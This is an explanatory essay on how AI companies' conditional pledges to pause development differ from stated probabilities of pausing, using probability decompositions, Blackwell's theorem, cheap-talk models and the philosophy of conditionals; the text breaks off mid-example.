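# Conditional pledges to pause AI development and stated probabilities of pausing

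## Two ways for an AI company to speak about pausing

An AI company may one day stop building or releasing its models because it judges them too dangerous. It can tell the public about that possibility in two ways, by making a promise with a condition attached or by giving a probability:

> "We will halt if our models cross a certain capability threshold."
>
> "We put a 30% chance on our halting."

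Both sentences are about a pause, meaning a stop to training or release for safety reasons. The promise is a conditional pledge, and the probability is a self-forecast, meaning an organization's forecast of its own decision.

A conditional pledge commits a company to pause if its models reach a stated level of ability. It doesn't indicate how likely the models are to reach that level, or when. A company could keep the pledge for twenty years and never pause if none of its models reached that level. In its short form, the pledge also doesn't specify who decides that a model has reached the level, which work stops, or what would allow the work to resume.

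The forecast does give a probability that the company will pause. But that number combines the chance that a reason to pause arises with the chance that the company then acts on it, so a listener cannot tell which of these the company doubts. The forecast also doesn't commit the company to pausing in any particular circumstance. If the company doesn't pause, even if a reason to do so arises, it has broken no promise, and a 30% forecast implied that not pausing was the more likely outcome.

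### Who would pause, and what would stop

This section concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to recognize catastrophic risk.

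A developer could stop at several points. The first is pretraining, the long and expensive run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. The company's staff may next use the model internally, to write code or run research, before the company releases it to outsiders. The California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, and it handles internal use through separate duties, including regular risk summaries to the state's emergency office. So a developer could truthfully say that it had stopped deploying a model, in the statute's sense, while its researchers kept using it every day.

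Company policies also differ on this point. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve company safety policies published at the time. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere had neither. These counts are from December 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy.

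A pause can also be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Anyone who had put a 30% probability on OpenAI "halting" would have had some trouble scoring the forecast, because it is unclear whether these steps count as a halt.

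Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the other extreme in *We're Not Ready* (2023), a worldwide pause with the force of regulation. It would stop general improvements in AI capability, the algorithmic research that contributes to them, and the building of more hardware for large training runs. Karnofsky thought such a pause, perhaps broken up by small and careful advances, could plausibly last for decades. Because "pause" can mean this or a company delaying one release by six weeks, the word means little unless the speaker says which activity stops and for how long.

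### The if-then commitment

The usual statement of the conditional pledge comes from Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Under a second clause, the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or development until the mitigations are ready. Karnofsky credits the name "if-then commitment" to an earlier paper, and companies had been publishing such policies since late 2023.

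Capability X is the capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a company says it will act. In Karnofsky's example, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to notes in the primer, the person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

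Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model until it can, and Karnofsky expects this would probably mean pausing further development at the first warning signs.

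The pause is therefore a fallback. The company's first promise is to have adequate safeguards, so a developer that crosses the threshold with them ready has kept its word without pausing. The shorthand "We will halt if our models cross a certain capability threshold" is somewhat misleading, because the trigger (the event in the "if" part of the pledge) is usually crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards.

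Some pledges add a condition about other companies. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, recount. The current Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)|

 commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In June 2026 Anthropic also backed a wider pause in AI development, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported.

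A company's pause may even depend on tests of another company's model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities should stop certain work and notify other developers, who then stop related work. The developers would resume only after adequate precautions are in place. The scheme has four versions, ranging from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal duty to pause.

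Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* that a conditional pause could win much broader support than an immediate one, because people who disagree about how near or how large the risks are could still agree to pause under stated conditions. He discloses at the start that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Writers in that debate call an immediate pause "unconditional", but the "unconditional probability of pausing" is the total chance that a company pauses, by a stated date, for any reason.

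### How anyone knows that a model has crossed

Unlike California's count of computing operations, which is a matter of arithmetic, capability thresholds mostly consist of words, and somebody has to judge whether a model fits them. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research is about as numerical as such definitions get. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at costs within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven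 difficult to operationalize".

The most direct test of the weapons threshold would be to give determined novices basic equipment, reference material and the AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. That experiment is out of the question, but the Carnegie Endowment primer lists more practical substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans but presents similar difficulties. A human expert can play a future AI over chat, and researchers can then use the transcripts to write questions for quick automated tests. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler still and consisted of asking the model questions about chemistry and biology.

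A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but a model that does well may still be unable to guide anyone through the real task. Testers can also miss an ability if they prompt the model poorly, or overestimate it if the model saw similar questions in training. To allow for this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that the company acts when tests suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof. OpenAI acted on that sort of uncertainty with its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra.

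A company may therefore declare that the trigger for a pause has occurred only long after the fact, or never. Outsiders usually have to learn whether the condition has been met from the company that made the pledge.

### What a 30% chance means for an event that happens once

A probability for a one-off event, such as a particular company's decision to halt AI development, expresses how confident the speaker is that it will happen, from 0% (certain that it will not) to 100% (certain that it will). A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can point to a long record of similar days, but no comparable record exists for the company's decision.

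A stated probability of pausing can be illustrated with a bet, such as a ticket that pays $100 if the company pauses by a given date and nothing otherwise. Someone who sincerely puts the chance at 30% should consider $30 a fair price for the ticket. Another person with different information might reasonably say 5% or 60%, and one outcome will not prove either of them wrong. For the probability to be usable, the speaker also has to specify what counts as a pause and by when, for example a stop of at least three months in training new models, before the end of 2028.

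The terms also matter because a company might pause when no pledged trigger has occurred or been declared, for example after a lawsuit, a security breach or a change of heart among its directors. Such an untriggered pause counts towards the unconditional probability but has no bearing on the company's resolve, which is the probability that it pauses given that the trigger has occurred. A listener who hears a pledge would most like to know the company's resolve, which cannot be worked out from the 30% alone.

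People already often give probabilities for one-off events in public argument about AI. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote of "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Those figures concern what may happen to the world, not whether a company will pause. Someone who thinks disaster quite likely might consider a pause by any given company almost certain or extremely unlikely.

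Who makes the forecast also matters. A company knows its unpublished test results and the state of its safeguards, and it can make its own forecast come true by deciding to pause. An outsider has only public documents and past conduct to go on, and doesn't control the decision. But a company describes itself with an audience in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. If Mowshowitz is right, an investor who took the filing at face value would underestimate Anthropic's resolve. A document written for safety researchers could easily overstate it.

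As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a probability that it will pause. The closest statements give no numbers. Anthropic writes in its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. On 6 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic should not pause unilaterally but should join a verifiable global pause that included China, and called the chances of one "very low", as reported in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). That is loosely a forecast, but a global pause depends on governments and rivals at least as much as on Anthropic. Reuters reported that in September Amodei had joined Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI in calling for a pause, but a call for a pause is not a promise or a prediction of one. The 30% is therefore an illustration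 throughout, not any company's estimate.

If an outsider could get only one of the two sentences from a company, which would be better evidence of whether a pause is coming? Which would give them grounds to hold the company to account if no pause came?

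## What a 30% chance of pausing contains

A company can come to pause in two ways. Either the trigger in its pledge occurs and the company acts on it, or the trigger does not occur and the company pauses anyway. No pause can belong to both cases, so the total is their sum:

> P(pause) = P(trigger) × resolve + P(no trigger) × P(pause without trigger)

The law of total probability gives a company's chance of pausing as h = pr + (1 − p)u, where p is the probability that the trigger occurs, r is the company's resolve (the probability that it pauses if the trigger occurs), and u is the probability that it pauses if the trigger does not occur. The equation holds only if every term refers to the same company, the same kind of pause and the same deadline.

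Suppose three imaginary companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each announce a 30% chance of pausing by the end of 2028.

| Company | Trigger (p) | Resolve (r) | Untriggered pause (u) | Total (h) | Chance that the trigger occurs and the company carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Birch | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cedar | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

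Alder will certainly pause if the trigger occurs, but probably won't have to. Birch thinks the trigger is very likely, but has a two-thirds chance of continuing if it occurs. Cedar might pause for some other reason, such as a lawsuit or a precaution. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports one such precaution, a six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 and that followed no particular incident. The last column gives the probability of the outcome that a pledge is meant to prevent. It is 60% at Birch and zero at Alder, a difference that the 30% figure doesn't show.

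Anthropic's chief executive holds a position similar to Alder's, but with a smaller p. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible. Taken at face value, this is a pledge with a resolve close to 1 and a trigger that Amodei evidently thinks unlikely. The overall probability of pausing would be small, and a reader who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the company lacked resolve.

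### Working back from the total to resolve

Someone who knows h and p can narrow down r, though often not by much. Rearranging the formula gives r = (h − (1 − p)u) / p, in which u is still unknown. If the company never pauses without a trigger, u is 0 and resolve takes its highest possible value, h/p. If the company always pauses without a trigger, u is 1 and resolve takes its lowest, (h − 1 + p)/p. Since resolve is itself a probability, it also has to stay between 0 and 1:

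> max(0, (h − 1 + p)/p) ≤ r ≤ min(1, h/p)

For a total of 30%, the limits are as follows.

| Probability of the trigger (p) | Lowest possible resolve | Highest possible resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

If the trigger has a 30% chance or less of occurring, an overall 30% chance of pausing is consistent with the company being certain to keep its word, certain to break it, or anything in between. If the trigger has a 50% chance, a reader can rule out only a chance above 60% that the company would pause if the trigger occurred. The range becomes narrow when the trigger is nearly certain, because there are few remaining cases in which the company might pause for other reasons. If the trigger were certain, the chance of a pause given the trigger would also be 30%.

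If p is 0.50, a reader who is confident from other evidence that u is no more than 10% can narrow the range for resolve from 0–0.60 to 0.50–0.60. But the reader has to use the same p as the company. Suppose Birch doesn't disclose its 90% estimate of the trigger, and a reader assumes 50%. The reader will think that Birch's resolve could be as high as 0.60, when it is 0.33.

In the forecasting question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The question concerns the product pr, since an untriggered pause would not count. The answer for all three companies was No. This is weak evidence about any company's willingness to pause, because the answer would be No whether the company found nothing dangerous or found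 something and went ahead.

### The steps between a threshold and a pause

The formula treats the trigger and the response as one event each. In practice a company that crosses a capability threshold has several more chances not to pause. With invented but not outlandish figures, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold without adequate safeguards | 0.6 | 0.60 |
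| The company declares the crossing | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| The pledge is still in force | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| The company acts on it | 0.9 | 0.19 |

A company with these odds could truthfully tell an interviewer that it was 90% sure to keep its pledge, because it has a 0.9 chance of acting once it has declared that the trigger was met and left the pledge unchanged. The measure of resolve that matters to the public is the chance of a pause given that a model really has crossed the threshold. If the company pauses only by keeping its pledge, that chance is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%.

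Events in the autumn of 2026 show how far declaring a threshold crossed can differ from crossing it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November the company told the US securities regulator it had determined that it met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's trajectory and the second is about a single model. Anyone who had put 60% on "the threshold being crossed" would have needed to say whether they meant by the company or by the model.

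METR had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (2026), from the news briefing Ghosts in the Machine, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

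Even a more candid company might not do much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's how to put it together. A figure of 0.7 for declaration therefore has to allow for honest confusion as well as reluctance.

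The third step is that the pledge survives, and Anthropic's record suggests that this is far from certain. Its original promise to pause lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a switch from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in binding themselves while competitors moved ahead. Under the current policy, Anthropic can publish a revision on the day it takes effect, provided the board has approved it. However, the July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, three weeks after the company had declared the research threshold met.

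Each probability in the chain has to be conditional on the steps above it. This matters most for the 0.5 probability that the pledge survives, which must describe a company that has just declared a threshold crossed. Such a company may be weeks from having to stop work on its best model, whereas in a quiet year it would gain little by rewriting its policy. An estimate based on quiet years would therefore be too high.

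The chain also leaves out some ways a company could pause. A company might rewrite its pledge and pause anyway, or pause without ever declaring that a model had crossed the threshold. If a company with these odds announces a 30% total, the other 11 percentage points must come from such pauses. There is a 79% chance that the company rewrites its pledge or never declares a crossing, so it must put the average chance of pausing in those cases at about 14%. Multiplying only the steps in the chain gives 19%, which underestimates the total.

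### Why the number moves

Suppose a company puts its chance of pausing at 30% in January and 40% in June. If it started with an even chance of the trigger, a resolve of 0.60 and no prospect of an untriggered pause, the figure could have risen because the trigger became more likely (p rose to 0.67), because the board became firmer (r rose to 0.80), or because a lawsuit gave the company another reason to stop (u rose to 0.20). The figure would also be about 40% if p rose to 0.90 and r fell to 0.44. A listener might well take the increase as a sign of growing caution, but in this last case the company has become less reliable, and the chance that the trigger occurs and the company ignores it has risen from 20% to 50%.

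A fall in a company's stated probability of pausing is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that the company has become safer. Better safeguards make the trigger for a pause less likely.

A stated chance of pausing depends on the period it covers. At a steady rate, a 30% chance over three years corresponds to about 11% a year and almost 70% over ten years. So "30%" without a date could come from a company that expects to pause fairly soon or from one that thinks a pause unlikely even in the long run. If the deadline is fixed, the probability falls as time runs out. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered announcements before 2026 of a safety pause in all training runs above a certain size. The pooled estimate was 5% in an early snapshot, later 2.5%, and 0.1% as the deadline approached.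 Forecasters may not have lost any faith in the companies, because at an unchanged monthly rate, a 5% chance over the question's 22 months leaves only about 0.2% for the last month.

The definition of a pause can matter as much as the date. Traders on *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a prediction market in the Solflare cryptocurrency app, at one point put a 13% chance on a pause before 2027. The question covers a halt to "any AI research training or development" at xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, which is far broader than stopping all large training runs. The market's rules also bar anyone with important non-public information from trading, so the price is meant to reflect only outsiders' views and cannot substitute for a company's forecast of its own decision.

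Anthropic's six-week delay might not satisfy those rules, because the company postponed one training run but continued its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled the delay and estimated that it set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even if a company were 95% sure it would make such a pause, that would give little comfort to someone who wants dangerous AI to arrive later.

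### Which statement is more informative

A credible pledge is evidence only about the resolve to pause if the trigger occurs, while the overall probability of pausing also depends on how likely the trigger is. There is a well-developed theory of when one source of evidence is simply more informative than another.

The statistician David Blackwell set out this theory in 1951, in *Comparison of Experiments*. An "experiment" here is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, such as a blood test or a company's announcement. One experiment is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, can do at least as well with the first as with the second. Blackwell's theorem gives a simpler test: this holds if and only if someone who sees the first signal could produce the second from it by a fixed procedure, which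 may include rolling dice, without knowing anything more about the world. Statisticians call the second signal a "garbling" of the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended an earlier proof that two ways of comparing experiments agree, so that it also covered experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

A temperature rounded to the nearest five degrees is a garbling of the exact temperature, so nobody could be better off with the rounded figure. Neither a thermometer nor a rain gauge is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, because a farmer worried about frost would want the thermometer and a farmer worried about floods would want the rain gauge.

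Resolve and the total turn out to be like the thermometer and the rain gauge. Suppose that p is either 0.3 or 0.9, that r is either 1/3 or 1, that untriggered pauses never happen, and that a reader considers all four combinations equally likely. The totals are:

| | Resolve 1/3 | Resolve 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger 0.3** | 0.10 | 0.30 (Alder) |
| **Trigger 0.9** | 0.30 (Birch) | 0.90 |

Neither resolve nor the total probability of pausing can be worked out from the other. If resolve is 1, the total could be 0.30 or 0.90, and if the total is 0.30, resolve could be 1/3 or 1. By Blackwell's theorem, each figure is therefore more useful than the other to some decision-maker.

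A software firm that builds its product on the company's models would want the total chance of a pause, because the reason for the pause makes no difference to the firm. It has to decide whether to reserve capacity with a second supplier in case the supply of new models stops. The reservation costs $15,000, and a pause without it would cost the firm $100,000, so the firm should reserve whenever the chance of a pause is above 15%. If the company states a total of 10%, the firm can skip the reservation and face an expected loss of $10,000 instead of a certain cost of $15,000. A statement of resolve would never change the firm's choice, because even if resolve is only 1/3, the average chance of a pause is 20%, which is still above 15%.

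The day after the trigger occurs, a government official can either rely on the company to stop or prepare a legal order to make it stop. Preparing an order is worth the trouble if the company's chance of stopping by itself is below 60%. The official therefore needs to know the company's resolve, and the probability of the trigger no longer matters. If the company had announced only a 30% total, the official would not know whether it was Alder or Birch. Birch would now be three times as likely as Alder, because its trigger was three times as probable, and the company's average chance of stopping would be 50%. The official would therefore prepare an order, and the effort would be wasted if the company were Alder.

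Investors planning around a company's revenue are mostly in the same position as the software firm. People mainly concerned with what happens when a model becomes dangerous are in the official's position, and an honest estimate of the company's resolve would be more useful to them than an honest estimate of the overall probability of pausing.

### A pledge that every company would make

Both examples assume that the company's statement is true. Blackwell's theory takes the link between the world and the signal as given, but a company chooses its words and cares what listeners conclude from them. A pledge also gives no figure for a company's resolve, and companies with very different levels of resolve might be happy to publish the same one.

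Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a value that a receiver does not, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. It shows that when their interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reveals only which of several broad ranges the value falls in. This result holds in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its approach alone.

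Suppose outsiders think a company's resolve is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and every company wants them to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact figures would not be credible, because each company would add a little and outsiders would learn to discount what they heard. Companies can still credibly call their resolve "low" if it is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. Outsiders then estimate 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 0.3 wants outsiders to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Companies below 0.3 do better with "low", and those above 0.3 do better with "high". Nothing more precise than these two words is credible at this level of exaggeration. If companies wanted outsiders to overestimate their resolve by 0.25 or more, outsiders would learn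 nothing even from these two words.

How much talk can convey therefore depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* show that a speaker can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, the two do no better than if the speaker had said nothing informative. An AI company recruiting safety-minded researchers probably wants them to think its resolve is as high as possible, whatever it really is. In that case, a company with low resolve has an incentive to copy the wording of a company with high resolve.

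A Bayesian update, which revises a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the problem is. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is steadfast, with a resolve of 0.9, and a 60% chance that it is weak, with a resolve of 0.2. The outsider's average estimate of its resolve is 0.48. The company then publishes a conditional pledge. The outsider believes that 95% of steadfast companies and 90% of weak ones would have done the same.

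> P(steadfast | pledge) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92 ≈ 0.41

The pledge raised the chance that the company is steadfast from 40% to 41%, and the estimate of its resolve from 0.48 to 0.49. The result depends almost entirely on how many weak companies would make the same pledge. If the consequences of breaking the pledge were severe enough that only 30% of weak companies would make it, the chance that the company is steadfast would rise to 68% and the estimate of its resolve to 0.675.

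With the original figures, a refusal would be far more informative than a pledge. Only 5% of steadfast companies and 10% of weak ones decline, so a company that declines has a 25% chance of being steadfast, and the estimate of its resolve drops to 0.375, a change more than ten times as large as the one the pledge produced. When many companies have similar safety policies, outsiders can therefore learn rather little from those policies and much more from a company's refusal to sign one.

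Breaking a real pledge usually has some consequences for whoever made it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosures that listeners can verify, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A published safety policy falls between the two, because a company that abandons it may lose recruits and the trust of regulators.

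A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said that the company's first policy would bind it even if it later wanted to act otherwise, and that outsiders should hold it accountable. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the employees were staking their own credibility on the pledge, which gave listeners some reason to believe it. The employees may also have been sincere, but a listener could not rely on that alone, because they did not control whether the company would keep the pledge.

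Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after the company rewrote the policy, many close observers believed it had broken its commitments. Some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. In the calculation above, this means treating a weak company as just as likely to make a pledge as a steadfast one. That seems too strong, since it ignores differences between companies and between kinds of pledge, but their reaction shows that one company's revision can reduce the value of another's promise.

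A stated total has the same weakness, because a company loses nothing by announcing 30% when its real estimate is 10%. It is harder to guess whether the company is overstating or understating its estimate, because that depends on whether it is addressing safety researchers or shareholders. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October 2026 that the company would not slow down on its own. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

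### Publishing the parts separately

A company that wanted to be informative could give several figures in place of one. Its statement might look like this:

> We think there is a 50% chance that the trigger will occur by the end of 2028. If it does, there is a 25% chance that we will already have weakened or withdrawn our pledge. If the pledge is still in force, there is an 80% chance that we will stop all large training runs for at least three months.

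Excluding pauses by other routes, these figures give a total probability of 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 30%. The software firm can calculate this total from the separate figures, and the official can multiply just the last two to get a resolve of 0.60. So as long as the company is honest, the separate figures are at least as informative for every reader, in Blackwell's sense, as either the total or the resolve. A complete account would also include a fourth figure for untriggered pauses.

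Readers could also replace the company's estimates with their own. Someone who has studied the company's models and puts the chance of the trigger at 80% would get a 48% chance of a pause, without having to guess what the company had assumed. If the company's total rose to 40% the following year, readers could tell from its new figures whether it had become more willing to pause or the trigger had become more likely.

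The probability that the pledge will be revised would probably be the most useful figure to add, because it is the one pledges most obviously lack and there is already some history to base it on. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and at least five of the eight revisions changed the definition or role of a capability threshold. Many of these changes were clarifications or added new thresholds, so this is not a count of broken promises. Still, if a company with a similar record said its pledge had a 95% chance of surviving unchanged for two years, that would be hard to believe.

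Parts of such a forecast already exist in words, though without numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards by 1 January 2027, and declared "moderate confidence" of success. It reached the goal on 6 October, as its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records. The company's prospectus came close to forecasting a trigger when it warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its research threshold. Zinner noted that the company declared it had met the threshold about a week later. Anthropic wanted to reach the roadmap goal, and a forecast of its own willingness to stop work would be considerably more awkward to publish.

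A company might refuse to give a probability that the trigger will be met because the estimate could show competitors how fast its research is going. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. But a single percentage reveals much less than the evidence behind it, and Anthropic had already told investors that the threshold was close.

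The objection to publishing a revision figure is more serious. A company that announces a 25% chance of withdrawing its pledge may make withdrawal easier, because employees and rivals will have started to plan for it and nobody can claim to be surprised. How much this matters depends on what outsiders already believe. If a company has never weakened a pledge, the announcement could seriously damage people's trust in its promise. It would do less damage to trust in Anthropic, because anyone who followed the events of February 2026 will already have estimated the chance that it revises its policy again, and that estimate could easily be higher than 25%.

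## Promise, intention and forecast in an "if" sentence

A company that publishes the sentence "If the threshold is crossed, we halt" could mean four different things by it.

| Reading | Longer version | If the trigger occurs and the company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | "You may hold us to halting if the trigger occurs." | The company has wronged the people it made the promise to. |
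| Conditional intention | "We have decided to halt if the trigger occurs." | The company has changed its mind or failed to act on its decision. |
| Conditional forecast | "If the trigger occurs, we will probably halt." | The less likely outcome has happened, or the estimate was poor. |
| Counterfactual claim | "If the trigger were to occur, we would halt." | The claim was false. |

A board can decide privately to halt without promising anyone that it will. It can also promise publicly to halt without intending to do so. Or it can expect the company to halt without having decided on it, perhaps because it thinks the engineers would refuse to continue.

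The forecast and the counterfactual claim sound almost alike but can have very different probabilities. Dorothy Edgington's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrates this with a pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but may well reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of keeping its cautious managers and a 20% chance of replacing them with reckless ones. The cautious managers would certainly halt after a trigger, but their careful safeguards mean they have only a 5% chance of facing one. The reckless managers would never halt and have a 60% chance of facing a trigger. The total probability of a trigger is 16%, and three quarters of that comes from the reckless managers, so the chance of a halt given a trigger is 25%. Yet there is an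 80% chance that the people in charge would halt if a trigger were to occur. The two figures differ because a trigger is also evidence about who is running the company.

If no trigger ever occurs, the company may still claim that it would have halted, and there can be evidence for that claim. In one of Edgington's examples, a speaker warns that anyone who goes into a building will get hurt. Nobody goes in, but the roof collapses, so the speaker can fairly claim to have been right. Minutes of a board meeting might provide similar evidence for a company.

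### Intending to halt and predicting a halt

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by comparing two sentences with the same grammar. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. Anscombe held that evidence justifies a prediction, while reasons for acting justify an intention.

Intentions and forecasts also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes down butter for that same purchase, the mistake is in the record. A company that intends to halt is in the shopper's position, and someone forecasting its behavior is closer to the detective's. When the company carries on after a trigger,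 the forecaster may need to correct an estimate, but the company doesn't repair its failure by correcting its policy document.

An "if" sentence can hide whether the speaker is stating an intention or making a forecast. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, points out that "I will do it if C" may announce an intention the speaker has already adopted, or predict one the speaker will form if C comes about. Likewise, a company that says it will pause if some condition is met may already have decided to do so, or it may be guessing what its board will decide when the time comes.

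The difference should be visible before any trigger occurs. Ferrero argues that a conditional intention is in full force as soon as someone adopts it, so that person must already take the steps needed to be ready. The intention must also fit with the person's other plans. A company that intends to halt would need someone with the authority to stop a training run, and it couldn't sensibly sign a contract to deliver the next model whatever happens. If it has made no preparations, outsiders have some reason to doubt that it formed the intention, though less reason if halting needs little preparation.

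A conditional intention covers fewer circumstances than an intention to act no matter what, but within those circumstances it can be just as firm.

Ferrero takes his examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*. Donna Elvira vows to tear out Don Giovanni's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. His refusal to return is a condition that limits her intention, since she will spare him if he comes back. Finding him is only something she must do to carry out that intention. In a pledge to halt, the trigger is the limiting condition, and finding out that it has occurred is like finding Don Giovanni.

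People also leave many of their conditions unstated. Leporello, Don Giovanni's servant, swears to leave his master whatever the consequences, then stays for four gold pieces. Similarly, a company may intend to halt only if its competitors do, without writing that down.

### Why the pledge is not "no trigger or a halt"

Logic textbooks usually treat "If A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. The pledge would then mean "Either the trigger does not occur, or we halt." This interpretation works well enough in mathematics but gives strange results when A is uncertain.

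Take a company with a 0.1 probability of the trigger and a resolve of 0.2, and suppose for simplicity that it never pauses without a trigger.

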